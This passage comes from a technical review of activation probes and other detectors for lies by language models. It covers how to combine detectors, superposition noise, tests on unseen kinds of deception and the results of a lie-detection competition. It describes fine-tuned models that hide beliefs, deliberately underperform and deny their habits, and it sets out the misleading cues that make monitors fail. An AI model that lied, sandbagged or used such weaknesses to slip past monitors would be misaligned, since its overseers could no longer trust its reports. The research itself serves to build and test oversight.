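Hollinsworth and colleagues combine layers with a milder nonlinearity. They turn each layer's score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), before averaging. Suppose two layers score one reply 6 and −1 and another reply 2 and 2. The plain averages are 2.5 and 2, so the first reply looks more deceptive. The average probabilities are 0.63 and 0.88, so the second does. Their rule therefore favours replies on which the layers agree over replies with one extreme score.

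### How much averaging can gain

The gain from averaging depends on the number of detectors, how good each one is, and how correlated their errors are. We assume *n* equally good detectors, each scaled so that honest replies average 0, deceptive replies average *d*, and the standard deviation within each class is 1. We also assume that any two detectors have the same correlation ρ within each class.

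Averaging leaves the distance *d* between the classes unchanged and reduces the noise. The variance of the average contains *n* variances of 1 and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ, all divided by *n*²:

variance = (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Dividing *d* by the square root of this gives the separation of the combined score:

separation = *d* √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

With normal noise, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The AUROC compares the scores of two random replies, and the difference between two scores has twice the variance of a single score, hence the √2.

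A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 has a separation of about 0.545. Combining copies of it that differ only in their noise gives these AUROCs:

| Detectors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Ten independent weak detectors make a respectable monitor. Ten with a correlation of 0.5 are slightly worse than two independent ones, and at 0.85, ten are only slightly better than one. As *n* grows, the combined separation approaches *d*/√ρ, where *d* is the separation of a single detector. Even an unlimited number of detectors with correlation ρ can therefore do no better than 1/ρ independent ones, which is two when ρ = 0.5.

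The difference is larger at a strict cut-off. At a 1% false positive rate, one of these detectors catches about 4% of the lies. Ten independent ones catch 27%, but ten with a correlation of 0.5 catch only 6%.

Natarajan and colleagues found correlations this high. The six probes in their most closely correlated group had an average correlation of 0.85, and would be equivalent to about 1.14 independent probes if that figure held within each class.

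#### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result about juries in 1785. If jurors err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right less than half the time, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right.

Another way to combine detectors is by majority vote. A detector with an AUROC of 0.65, with its cut-off midway between the class averages, is right about 61% of the time. A majority vote of eleven such detectors, if they are independent, is right 77% of the time. Averaging their scores before applying a cut-off raises this to 82%, because a vote discards how far each score was from its cut-off.

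People often cite the theorem in favour of combining many weak judges, but both its conditions are hard to meet here. Probes trained on similar data share their errors, and on an unfamiliar kind of deception they may all be right less than half the time.

Correlation also reduces the accuracy of human groups. In *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, Hays (1995) had eight people judge, alone and in groups of up to seven, whether nine gauges on a screen showed a signal or only noise. Hays compared their performance with Sorkin and Dai's 1994 model of an ideal group, which uses a weighted sum of the members' estimates. As the model predicted, accuracy rose with group size and fell when the members' displays were correlated. Larger groups fell further short of the ideal, but people have to agree on an answer by talking, which detectors don't have to do.

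### Superposition as noise

Superposition is one reason why a reading can be weak even when the probe has found the right direction. Suppose a probe reads exactly along a deception feature of length 1 in a space of *N* dimensions. Any other active feature adds its overlap with that direction to the score. If its direction is random and its length is also 1, the squares of its *N* coordinates add up to 1 and each averages 1/*N*. The overlap therefore has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/*N*. For *m* active features with independent random directions, the variances add up:

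interference variance ≈ *m*/*N*

With 400 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the noise variance is 0.098, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31. A deception feature active at strength 1 is then 3.2 standard deviations above the noise, for an AUROC of about 0.99. At strength 0.3, the AUROC is only 0.75. By this calculation, superposition matters most when the deception feature is weakly active.

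There is some evidence for the 1/*N* part in real models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the directions each model uses to turn its final activation into next-token scores, and found that the average squared overlap between them was roughly proportional to 1/*N*.

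However, those directions belong to tokens, so they are weak evidence about a deception feature in a middle layer. In the small networks that Liu and colleagues trained, the most common features had overlaps close to the theoretical minimum, while rarer ones overlapped more. If a model's deception feature is rare, *m*/*N* may underestimate its interference.

A fitted probe can read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own, and Shi and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce the error. When *F* equally active features are spread as evenly as possible over *N* dimensions, reading each feature along its own direction gives *F*/*N* times the squared error of the best linear readout.

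This does not improve detection. In that arrangement, the best readout uses the same directions multiplied by *N*/*F*. Shrinking every score by the same factor brings the estimates closer to the true values but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Fitting improves the ranking only when some interfering features are more active than others, because the probe can then tilt away from those that interfere most.

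Some interference cannot be undone at the layer where it occurs. Shi and colleagues describe three features in a plane, at 120° to one another. When only one is active, the readings for the other two are minus half its strength, and a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers all three exactly. But when all three are equally active, they cancel and the activation is zero. The activation is also zero when none is active, so no number of detectors on it could distinguish the two cases.

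#### What averaging removes

Averaging ten readings with independent interference reduces the standard deviation of that interference from 0.31 to 0.10. But the interference isn't independent when ten probes read the same activation. Each probe's direction is a slightly wrong estimate of the ideal one, and averaging cancels some of those fitting errors. The other features active in that activation are the same for all ten probes, so averaging doesn't remove the interference they cause along the ideal direction.

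Averaging over tokens helps to the extent that different features are active at each token. Features for particular words change from token to token, but those for the topic, the language or the role the model is playing probably stay active throughout the reply, so averaging does little to reduce their effect on the score.

Different layers are less independent than they seem, because the residual stream carries earlier interference forward. Let *V* be the variance of the interference at an early layer and *U* the variance that later layers add, independently of what was there before. If two probes read along the same direction before and after those additions, the correlation between their errors is

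ρ = √(*V* / (*V* + *U*))

If the layers between the two readings add variance equal to a quarter of what was already there, the correlation ρ between the readings is 0.89. If they add an equal amount, ρ is still 0.71, and the two readings are equivalent to only 1.17 independent ones.

Adjacent layers have much in common. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) cites a similarity above 0.99 between them, after allowing for rotation. This similarity drops substantially when the part carried forward from one layer to the next is removed. The paper attributes the redundancy to the transformer's design rather than to a fault in training. According to *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), adjacent layers are more alike in larger models. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most features in the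 residual stream stayed relatively unchanged from layer to layer.

None of these figures measures how correlated two lie detectors' errors are. A similarity of 0.99 describes the whole activation, and the signal for a lie may be in the small part that changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes of Poulis and colleagues went from almost perfectly wrong to right on negated statements within a few layers. Adjacent layers are still a poor place to look for independent errors, but we can only tell from the detectors' scores whether two layers are redundant.

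A builder can also separate what a layer adds from what it inherits. *ReSAE* (2026) does this to train sparse autoencoders, by predicting a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's and keeping what the prediction misses. The same idea would help lie detection if the signal enters the residual stream between the two layers. The earlier reading would then contain only interference, and subtracting it from the later reading would remove the interference they share. Plain averaging can't do this because it never subtracts. But if the signal is already present at the earlier layer, subtraction removes some of it too.

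### Choosing a combination rule

#### Averaging

Detectors' scores must be on a comparable scale before they are averaged, or the detector with the widest spread will dominate. In one analysis, Natarajan and colleagues subtracted each probe's median score on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. This aligns the centres of the scores but not their spreads, so a builder should also divide each score by that probe's standard deviation on honest replies.

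Equal weights are reasonable when the detectors are about equally good, or when there are too few labelled replies to show which is better. They work poorly when a weak detector shares most of its noise with a good one. Suppose two detectors have separations of 1 and 0.5, giving AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.64, and a within-class correlation of 0.8. Averaging their scores gives an AUROC of 0.71, which is worse than using the better detector alone.

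#### Learned weights

The best linear weights for these two detectors are 2 for the good one and −1 for the weak one, which give an AUROC of 0.79. The weak detector gets a negative weight even though it does better than chance, because most of what it measures is noise that also affects the good one. Subtracting it cancels more noise than signal, so it serves as a side detector, like the one for terse replies.

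This also qualifies the ceiling in the table above, which assumes equally good detectors. When their separations differ and every pair has the correlation ρ, the best weights give

separation² = *n* × (variance of the *d*s) / (1 − ρ) + *n* × (mean of the *d*s)² / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The last term levels off as *n* grows, as the gain from averaging does. The first term keeps growing if the detectors keep differing in quality, because the weaker detectors can be used to estimate the shared noise and subtract it.

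In practice the weights come from limited data, and subtracting one score helps only while the correlation holds. If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in deployment, the weights of 2 and −1 give an AUROC of 0.70, while the plain average gives 0.75. A builder who expects the data to shift has good reason to prefer equal weights, or at least to forbid negative weights that have no clear explanation.

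The usual way to learn the weights is logistic regression on the detectors' scores. The regression needs labelled replies that were not used to train the detectors, because a probe's scores on its own training examples give little indication of how much to trust it.

#### The maximum, or "any detector fires"

A specialist that reacts to one kind of lie contributes little to an average with fifteen detectors that don't. Flagging a reply whenever any detector fires avoids this dilution, but the false alarms add up. If sixteen independent detectors each flag 1% of honest replies, the share that at least one of them flags is

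1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

To keep the total at 1%, each detector can flag only 1 − 0.99^(1/16), or about 0.06%, of honest replies. Only about six in 10,000 honest replies would exceed that cut-off, so a set of 1,000 is too small to estimate the cut-off.

Detectors with correlated errors raise many of their false alarms on the same replies, so the total is below 15%, and a limit of 0.06% each is stricter than necessary. The easier method is to put the scores on a common scale, take the highest one for each honest reply, and set a single cut-off that 1% of those maxima exceed. This accounts for the overlap without a separate estimate. A detector that often fires on harmless role-play will still use up most of the allowed false alarms.

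Requiring two detectors to fire is a useful compromise when several react to the same lie. If sixteen independent detectors each catch 20% of lies with 1% false positives, requiring at least two to fire catches 86% of lies with 1.1% false positives. Requiring a majority, at least nine of the sixteen, would catch only about 0.15% of lies. Condorcet's majority rule suits cut-offs midway between the classes, but monitors use stricter ones.

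#### Gating

A gate chooses which detector to use, for instance by classifying the conversation. If it chooses correctly, it avoids both dilution and the extra false alarms. EleutherAI's entry in the lie-detection competition used a simple gate that applied the activation probe only to some of the conversations that involved tools. The hindsight result of Natarajan and colleagues amounts to a perfect gate that chooses for whole datasets.

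The table compares three of these rules for sixteen detectors with independent normal noise and an overall false positive rate of 1%. In the first case, all the detectors react weakly to the lie. In the second, one specialist detector reacts strongly and the rest perform at chance.

| Rule | Share of lies caught: all react weakly (AUROC 0.65 each) | Share of lies caught: one reacts strongly (AUROC 0.993) |
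|---|---|---|
| Average | 44% | 7% |
| Any detector fires | 6% | 61% |
| Perfect gate | 4% | 88% |

The best rule depends almost entirely on whether the detectors react to the same lies. This holds even when the weights are learned. If the training data contains sixteen equally common kinds of lie, and a different specialist reacts to each, the best linear weights are equal and the result is again 7%.

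The gate in the table always chooses the right specialist. A gate that did so less than about 69% of the time would do worse than the "any detector fires" rule. When each known threat has its own specialist, taking the maximum score therefore seems the safer starting point, unless the type of conversation reliably shows which detector to use. When the scores are noisy readings of the same signal, averaging them is clearly better.

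### Training the combination jointly

A wide probe learns what to read and how to combine it at the same time. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared this approach with averaging the scores of already trained probes. They used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents secretly pursue a side task. One of their two ensembles averages linear probes and the other averages small neural networks (MLPs), with one probe per layer. Both read only the last token before the end-of-turn marker.

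Their two wide probes read every token of the final exchange. The EFC (early-fusion covariance) probe joins the activations from all the layers at each token and compresses them. It then uses the average of the compressed activations over the tokens and how their entries vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that passes information first between tokens and then between layers. All four designs use the same six layers.

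On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot:

| Probe | Trainable numbers for Kimi K3 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six linear probes | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| Average of six MLP probes | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| EFC | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since EFC beats the MLP ensemble with half as many trainable parameters. Joint reading seems to matter, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the layers or the tokens are responsible, because the wide probes gained access to both. The wide probes also consistently beat the ensembles on a separate test, where a hint led models to abandon an answer they otherwise always gave. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend wide probes based on these cases, though averaging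 was nearly as good for the other large models.

A more flexible way to combine scores doesn't always perform better, even when it includes the simpler one as a special case. EleutherAI tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, on two small Gemma models. The tasks included sorting news articles and recognizing attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but not detecting lies. The attention probes mostly outperformed a probe on the average activation when they had eight sets of token weights, known as heads, but the results were mixed with one head.

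On a second group of datasets, where a probe on the last token was better than one on the average, the attention probes were not clearly better than the last-token probe. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe exactly by putting all its weight on the last token, but it has to learn to do so from limited data. Going from one head to two improved accuracy about as much as going from two to eight. Overlapping errors would produce this kind of diminishing return.

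### Deciding whether to add another detector

The formula for equally good detectors is useful for planning, but real candidates differ, and a builder usually considers them one at a time. Let *D* be the separation of the current combined score, *d* the candidate's separation and *r* the within-class correlation between their scores. With the best weight for the candidate, the new separation is

*D*²_new = *D*² + (*d* − *rD*)² / (1 − *r*²)

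The candidate adds nothing when *d* = *rD*. Suppose the current ensemble has a separation of 2 (an AUROC of 0.92) and the candidate has a separation of 1 (0.76). At a correlation of 0.5, the candidate adds nothing to the ensemble, although it is a fair detector alone. At 0.1, it raises the AUROC to about 0.94. At 0.8, it also raises the AUROC to about 0.94, but only with a negative weight, so the gain depends on the correlation staying the same in use.

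The better the ensemble is, the less correlated with it a new detector must be to help. The same candidate adds nothing at a correlation of 1 when *D* = 1, but at a correlation of only 0.25 when *D* = 4, so the first few detectors tend to bring most of the gain.

A builder can estimate all three quantities from held-out replies, but small gains are hard to confirm. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive replies, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.02. The difference between the old and new ensembles on the same replies has a smaller standard error, because the two AUROCs share much of their sampling error. But a builder who tries twenty candidate detectors on those 200 replies and keeps every one that raises the AUROC by 0.01 will still keep some that help only on that sample.

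## How to test detectors on kinds of deception they were not trained on

Two hundred held-out replies can show whether a new detector helps with the kinds of lies in those replies. But a monitor in use will also have to detect kinds of lies that nobody has collected. Builders can best approximate that test by leaving some known kinds of deception out of training and measuring how well the detectors do on them.

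### Setting up the test

The builder should hold out whole datasets, not random rows. Rows from one dataset share a format, a subject and a reason for lying, and a probe can use any of these to score well on rows it has never seen. In the forum study of five small models whose role-play probes inverted, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out rows of the probes' own datasets, but 0.468 across 30 tests on other datasets. On deliberate underperformance, probes reached at least 0.99 on held-out rows even in a 1-billion-parameter model. The replies were multiple-choice, so the probes may have found a shortcut in the format.

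A held-out dataset is still an easy test if it resembles the training data. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on pairs of honest and deceptive examples with identical replies but opposite instructions, and three of the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. The best score was 0.992 on a separate set of 54 examples built in the same way, but only 0.706 on role-plays where the replies themselves differ. Held-out datasets should therefore differ from the training data in several respects, including the reason for lying, the format, and whether the lie shows in the instructions or in the reply.

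The builder should report the results as a complete table, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set, because averages hide inversions. A probe that scores 0.9 on one dataset and 0.1 on another has the same average as a probe that performs at chance on both.

A score slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance rather than an inversion. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive replies, a useless detector's score has a standard error of about 0.04, so anything between 0.42 and 0.58 is consistent with chance. A useless detector tested on 28 such datasets has about an even chance of scoring below 0.42 at least once. Counting only scores below 0.37 as inversions reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 2%.

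Wrong labels can also distort the results. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the labels on Llama 3.3 70B's replies to the multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects in Liars' Bench. Its answers differed from 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. If all the disputed labels were wrong, and the errors were unrelated to the detector's scores, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.77. Such random errors move AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it, so they don't explain inversions.

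#### Honest replies that look suspicious

The test also needs, as controls, honest replies that a poor detector would flag as lies. Role-play and fiction can supply them. Smith and colleagues argue that a model in a fictional scenario may just be following an instruction to play a deceptive character, without trying to mislead anyone, so role-play is a doubtful example of deception. A builder could include a character who tells the truth, a requested story about a swindler, and an honest answer to a question about fraud. If these score as high as real lies, the detector is probably responding to the subject matter rather than to deception.

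The best controls are honest answers that closely match the lies. Some of Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models conceal a belief about the user's gender. The team asked these models 78 questions about it and 80 about things they had no hidden belief about, such as the user's age or hair colour. Denying a belief is a lie in the first group and honest in the second.

Builders should report the false-positive rate separately for each control, at the cut-off the monitor will use. A detector can rank lies above honest replies within every dataset and still flag all the fiction as deceptive.

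A detector can sometimes tell false replies from true ones without reading the model's internals, even when the replies are identical. EleutherAI built 120 conversations that all end with Gemma 3 27B denying, in the same words, that it knows the answer to a trivia question. The denial is false in half of them, where the model had answered the question correctly in all five earlier trials, and true in the other half, where it had failed every time. Three other language models that saw only the text told the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to predict which questions Gemma could answer. A probe's score on such a test therefore means little without a text-only score for comparison.

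### Probes for correct answers fail on new tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested every train-test pair among seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Three models with up to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and another model marked the answers. The team fitted logistic regression to the activation at or near the end of each answer.

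The labels record only whether an answer is correct, and most of the wrong answers are presumably honest mistakes, so these probes measure something closer to confidence than to lying. The study is still useful for lie detection because it tested several ways of combining probes.

The probes transferred between three datasets of factual questions but mostly failed elsewhere, especially with biology and arithmetic. Performance still dropped substantially on every dataset when the probes were trained on the other six.

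The team then combined the six probes trained on the other datasets into a linear ensemble, using labelled examples from the seventh to find the best weighted sum of their directions. Even with weights fitted to that dataset, the ensemble did worse than a probe trained directly on it, so no weighted sum of the six directions could capture all of the signal.

A more flexible combination didn't help either. The team trained 16 small neural networks on the six datasets, with a gate that learned which networks to use for each answer. The gate could only choose among networks that had not been trained on the seventh dataset. On that dataset, the combination did no better than a single linear probe trained on the same six, even when the team used the seventh to choose the training settings.

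One linear probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the seven separate probes, and so did the sum of the separate probes' directions. This agrees with the earlier evidence from joint training that one direction can detect many known kinds of falsehood.

The word "orthogonal" in the title of Azizian and colleagues' paper is too strong. They apply it to cosine similarities below 0.5, but two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so even 0.3 would be far from orthogonal. Cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much performance a probe lost on another dataset. The covariance-weighted measure that Ying and colleagues used on their own data might have explained more.

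#### A safe cut-off can make the detector useless

Azizian and colleagues also tried to set a cut-off that would accept at most 30% of the wrong answers, even on a new task. They used conformal prediction, which chooses a cut-off from calibration examples and guarantees that the limit holds if new data resembles those examples. A stricter version allows for differences between tasks.

| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile across tasks | Correct answers accepted |
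|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The strictest method kept errors below the limit on most tasks, but it rejected three quarters of the correct answers. A lie detector with a cut-off this strict would flag most honest replies. No cut-off will work well if the probe ranks the new data badly.

### Role-play exposes what lie probes rely on

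Lie probes also fail on unfamiliar data, and tests with role-play have helped explain why. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions, on models playing people with false beliefs. The 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as a persona, giving 8,916 replies. The team kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly.

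In the easier version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, which is an assistant prompt for true answers and a persona prompt for false ones. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognizing the prompt. In the harder version, both answers follow the persona prompt. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes.

| Training data of the probe | Llama 3.3 70B, original prompts | Llama 3.3 70B, persona prompt for both | Gemma 3 27B, persona prompt for both | Gemma 4 31B, persona prompt for both |
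|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
| Paired honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.751 | 0.838 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| The team's own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

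With the original prompts, all these probes look usable on Llama. The harder version reverses the scores of some and hardly affects others. The most stable published probe was trained on nearly 130,000 replies in which each prompt has both a true and a false answer. The prompt alone therefore couldn't predict the label, which is probably why this probe did so well.

Unnatural text alone doesn't explain the detectors' failures on the harder test. That test supplies a true answer that the persona would not normally have given, so Von Klinski and colleagues checked whether this mattered by placing both the true and false answers after the assistant prompt instead. The average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.68 after the persona prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

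#### Three misleading cues

The team suspected that the probes were responding to cues that usually accompany truth, so for each cue they built a test in which it accompanies the false answer instead. In the brackets test, the false answer follows the instructions and the true one breaks them. In another, the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, so it learns to expect a wrong answer next. The last test describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to give either answer.

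Every published probe failed at least one of these tests on Llama. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three but only 0.171 on the harder persona test. A probe that passes tests for known cues may therefore still rely on cues nobody has thought of.

The team's own probe is very similar to the one trained on true and false statements in chat format. The main change was to add questions with an instruction to always answer "yes" or always answer "no", whichever is wrong. On Llama, this raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on the brackets test and from 0.885 to 0.976 on the harder persona test. The perfect score is unsurprising because the new training examples separate truth from obedience, as the brackets test does. The gain on personas is better evidence that the probe generalizes, but it scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 when the model played a wizard from the Harry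 Potter books.

### Lies that models learned in training

Prompting a model to lie puts an instruction in the conversation that a probe can detect. Fine-tuning can make a model lie without such an instruction. Cooney and colleagues compared the two methods.

The prompted-lie data uses 64 prompts that encourage lying, through pressure, role-play or direct orders, and 64 that encourage honesty. The questions are trivia that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The trained lies come from 13 fine-tuned models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. These models have hidden habits, such as inventing academic citations or deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. Their chain of thought mentions the habit, but their replies deny it.

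The team fitted each detector separately to each fine-tuned model, so none of the probes was out of date. The table gives the medians for these models and for prompted lies on the same base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
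| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The paired-instruction probe seems to have lost almost all its signal when measured by balanced accuracy, but not when measured by AUROC. The cut-off can explain the gap. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has a balanced accuracy of about 0.54 when its cut-off allows 1% false positives, and 0.68 when the cut-off is midway between the class means. The probe's ranking did get worse, but a strict cut-off makes it look as if no signal remains.

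A control experiment separated the effect of the kind of lie from the effect of fine-tuning. The team prompted an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B to conceal what it knew about the user's gender, as some of the fine-tuned models do. The paired-instruction probe again had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it can't handle this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened it. A test that changed both the kind of lie and the way it was induced would not have revealed this difference between the probes.

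Training the paired-instruction probe on more varied instructions didn't help it detect prompted lies. When Cooney and colleagues trained it on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied pairs, its median balanced accuracy across 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

Another language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, the best result by far. But the test favoured it, because the team had discarded replies whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Lies would be harder to detect this way in a model that didn't write out its reasoning.

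It is unclear whether lies become easier to detect as models improve. All the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried worked better on more capable models, but only for prompted lies. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to detect, without access to a model's internals, when it is hiding knowledge. The classifiers did no better than chance on any model with more than 70 billion parameters, and didn't transfer reliably to new kinds of model or new topics.

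### What happened in Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, the research groups Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric held Aletheia's Quest, the lie-detection competition that EleutherAI entered. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for models from three families. Some of the models had been fine-tuned to lie in different styles. The organizers scored the detectors on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, whose contents the teams could not see. Only one of the two tracks allowed access to the models' internals.

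EleutherAI's system that did not use model internals used a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The judge answered the user's question before seeing the reply, listed the factual claims in the reply, and then decided whether the reply was honest. It decided twice, with the options in a different order each time, to cancel any preference for the first or second option.

For the other track, EleutherAI added two signals. For the first, it showed the suspect model its own conversation as if someone else had written it, asked whether the reply was accurate and honest, and measured how strongly the model preferred "no" to "yes". This measurement counted as much as the judge's score. The second signal was one linear probe, behind the gate for tool use and uncheckable claims described earlier. The table compares both systems with the organizers' baselines.

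| Detector (AUROC) | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, Nemotron | Notus, Qwen | Notus, Gemma | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge, text only | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.758 |
| Baseline mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 | 0.644 |
| Baseline follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 | 0.632 |
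| Baseline Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI without internals | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI with internals | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 | 0.945 |

Using internals raised the mean score from 0.926 to 0.945, but the models' self-assessment probably explains more of that gain than the probe does. About half of the gain comes from Qwen on Notus, and the score for Nemotron on Notus fell. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3.5 27B was very good at judging its own conversations, while the Gemma and Nemotron models were not.

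When the baseline probes failed, they mostly performed at about chance. Seven of their 18 scores are below 0.5, but if about half of the 400 replies in each dataset were lies, only the score of 0.338 is low enough to show clearly that a probe had lies and honest replies reversed. All three probes did well with Qwen on Iris, so testing that combination alone would have been very misleading.

EleutherAI later tested probes on 28 datasets with 6,168 replies, including factual lies, false denials of knowledge, hidden actions by agents and deliberate underperformance. Every fixed probe fell below chance on at least one dataset. For each of the five linear probes, at least one of these below-chance results was statistically significant. In response, EleutherAI proposed a set of narrow probes, which remains untested.

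The leaderboard scores are probably somewhat too high, because teams could submit every 30 minutes and EleutherAI's two researchers tried around 290 detector variants over the month. Another team, SAIN Groningen, reached about 0.97 with the model's internals and 0.95 without them on the final day. Its method combined a fine-tuned model, a single pass over each conversation and a lot of prompting.

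### What averaging can repair

An ensemble could survive inversions if only a few of its detectors inverted on any one dataset. Suppose ten detectors make independent errors and each separates the classes by 0.5, for an AUROC of 0.64. Averaging them multiplies the separation by √10, to 1.58, and raises the AUROC to 0.87.

Now suppose that three of them invert on a new kind of lie, so that their separation becomes −0.5. The average separation is

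(7 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.2

Multiplying by √10 gives 0.63, for an AUROC of 0.67. The ensemble is now only slightly better than one working detector, but it is still better than guessing. Other numbers of inverted detectors give these results:

| Inverted detectors out of ten | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.13 |

If all ten detectors invert for a shared reason, averaging them would lower the AUROC from 0.36 for each detector alone to 0.13, because averaging removes noise even when the signal is inverted.

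Both patterns appear in the results of von Klinski and colleagues. On the quiz that rewarded wrong answers, only one of the nine published probes fell below 0.5 on Llama, so averaging them would probably have worked. On the brackets test, eight of the nine fell below 0.5, and seven of those fell below 0.2. The probes came from different teams and datasets, but nearly all seem to have learned to associate truth with following instructions.

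Inverted detectors are hard to spot without labels. They correlate negatively with working ones, but only weakly. If half the replies are deceptive, two working detectors from the example have a correlation of about 0.06 across all replies, and a working and an inverted one have about −0.06. Distinguishing either value from zero takes roughly 1,200 replies. If only 1% of replies are deceptive, the correlations are even smaller, and detecting them takes more than 600,000 replies. In practice, any other error the detectors shared would hide such small correlations. Comparing detectors also can't reveal that all of them are inverted, because they would still agree with one another.

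A few labeled examples are much more informative. With ten honest examples and ten examples of a new kind of lie, an AUROC of 0.2 is just over two standard errors below 0.5. If a weak detector's AUROC has dropped to 0.36, it takes about 35 examples of each to reach the same margin. A builder who can collect even this many examples should do so before adding more detectors.

### Choosing signals instead of adding them

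If several detectors rely on the same misleading cue, removing the cue can help more than adding another detector. Suppose a probe uses two independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Lies raise the first number by 1 in every dataset. They raise the second by 2 in the training data but lower it by 1 in a new dataset. The best direction for the training data is (1, 2), which has an AUROC of 0.94 on that data but 0.38 on the new dataset. A probe that uses only the first number scores 0.76 on both. Ten more probes fitted to the same training data would all rely on the second number too.

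*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B. Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars trained probes on role-play and tested them on deliberate underperformance and on two insider-trading datasets, one in which a trader reports on its trades and another in which someone asks the trader to confirm that it used no inside information. Yoo and Skapars computed the principal components of the role-play activations and kept the 100 with the most variance.

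They first used labels from the test dataset to find out which components transfer. Starting with none, they added whichever component most improved the AUROC on that dataset, refitted the probe on role-play, and repeated this until the gain was no more than 0.001. They used the test labels to choose the components but fitted the probe's weights only on role-play. The search kept between 8 and 15 components on average, depending on the dataset.

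| Probe (AUROC) | Insider-trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
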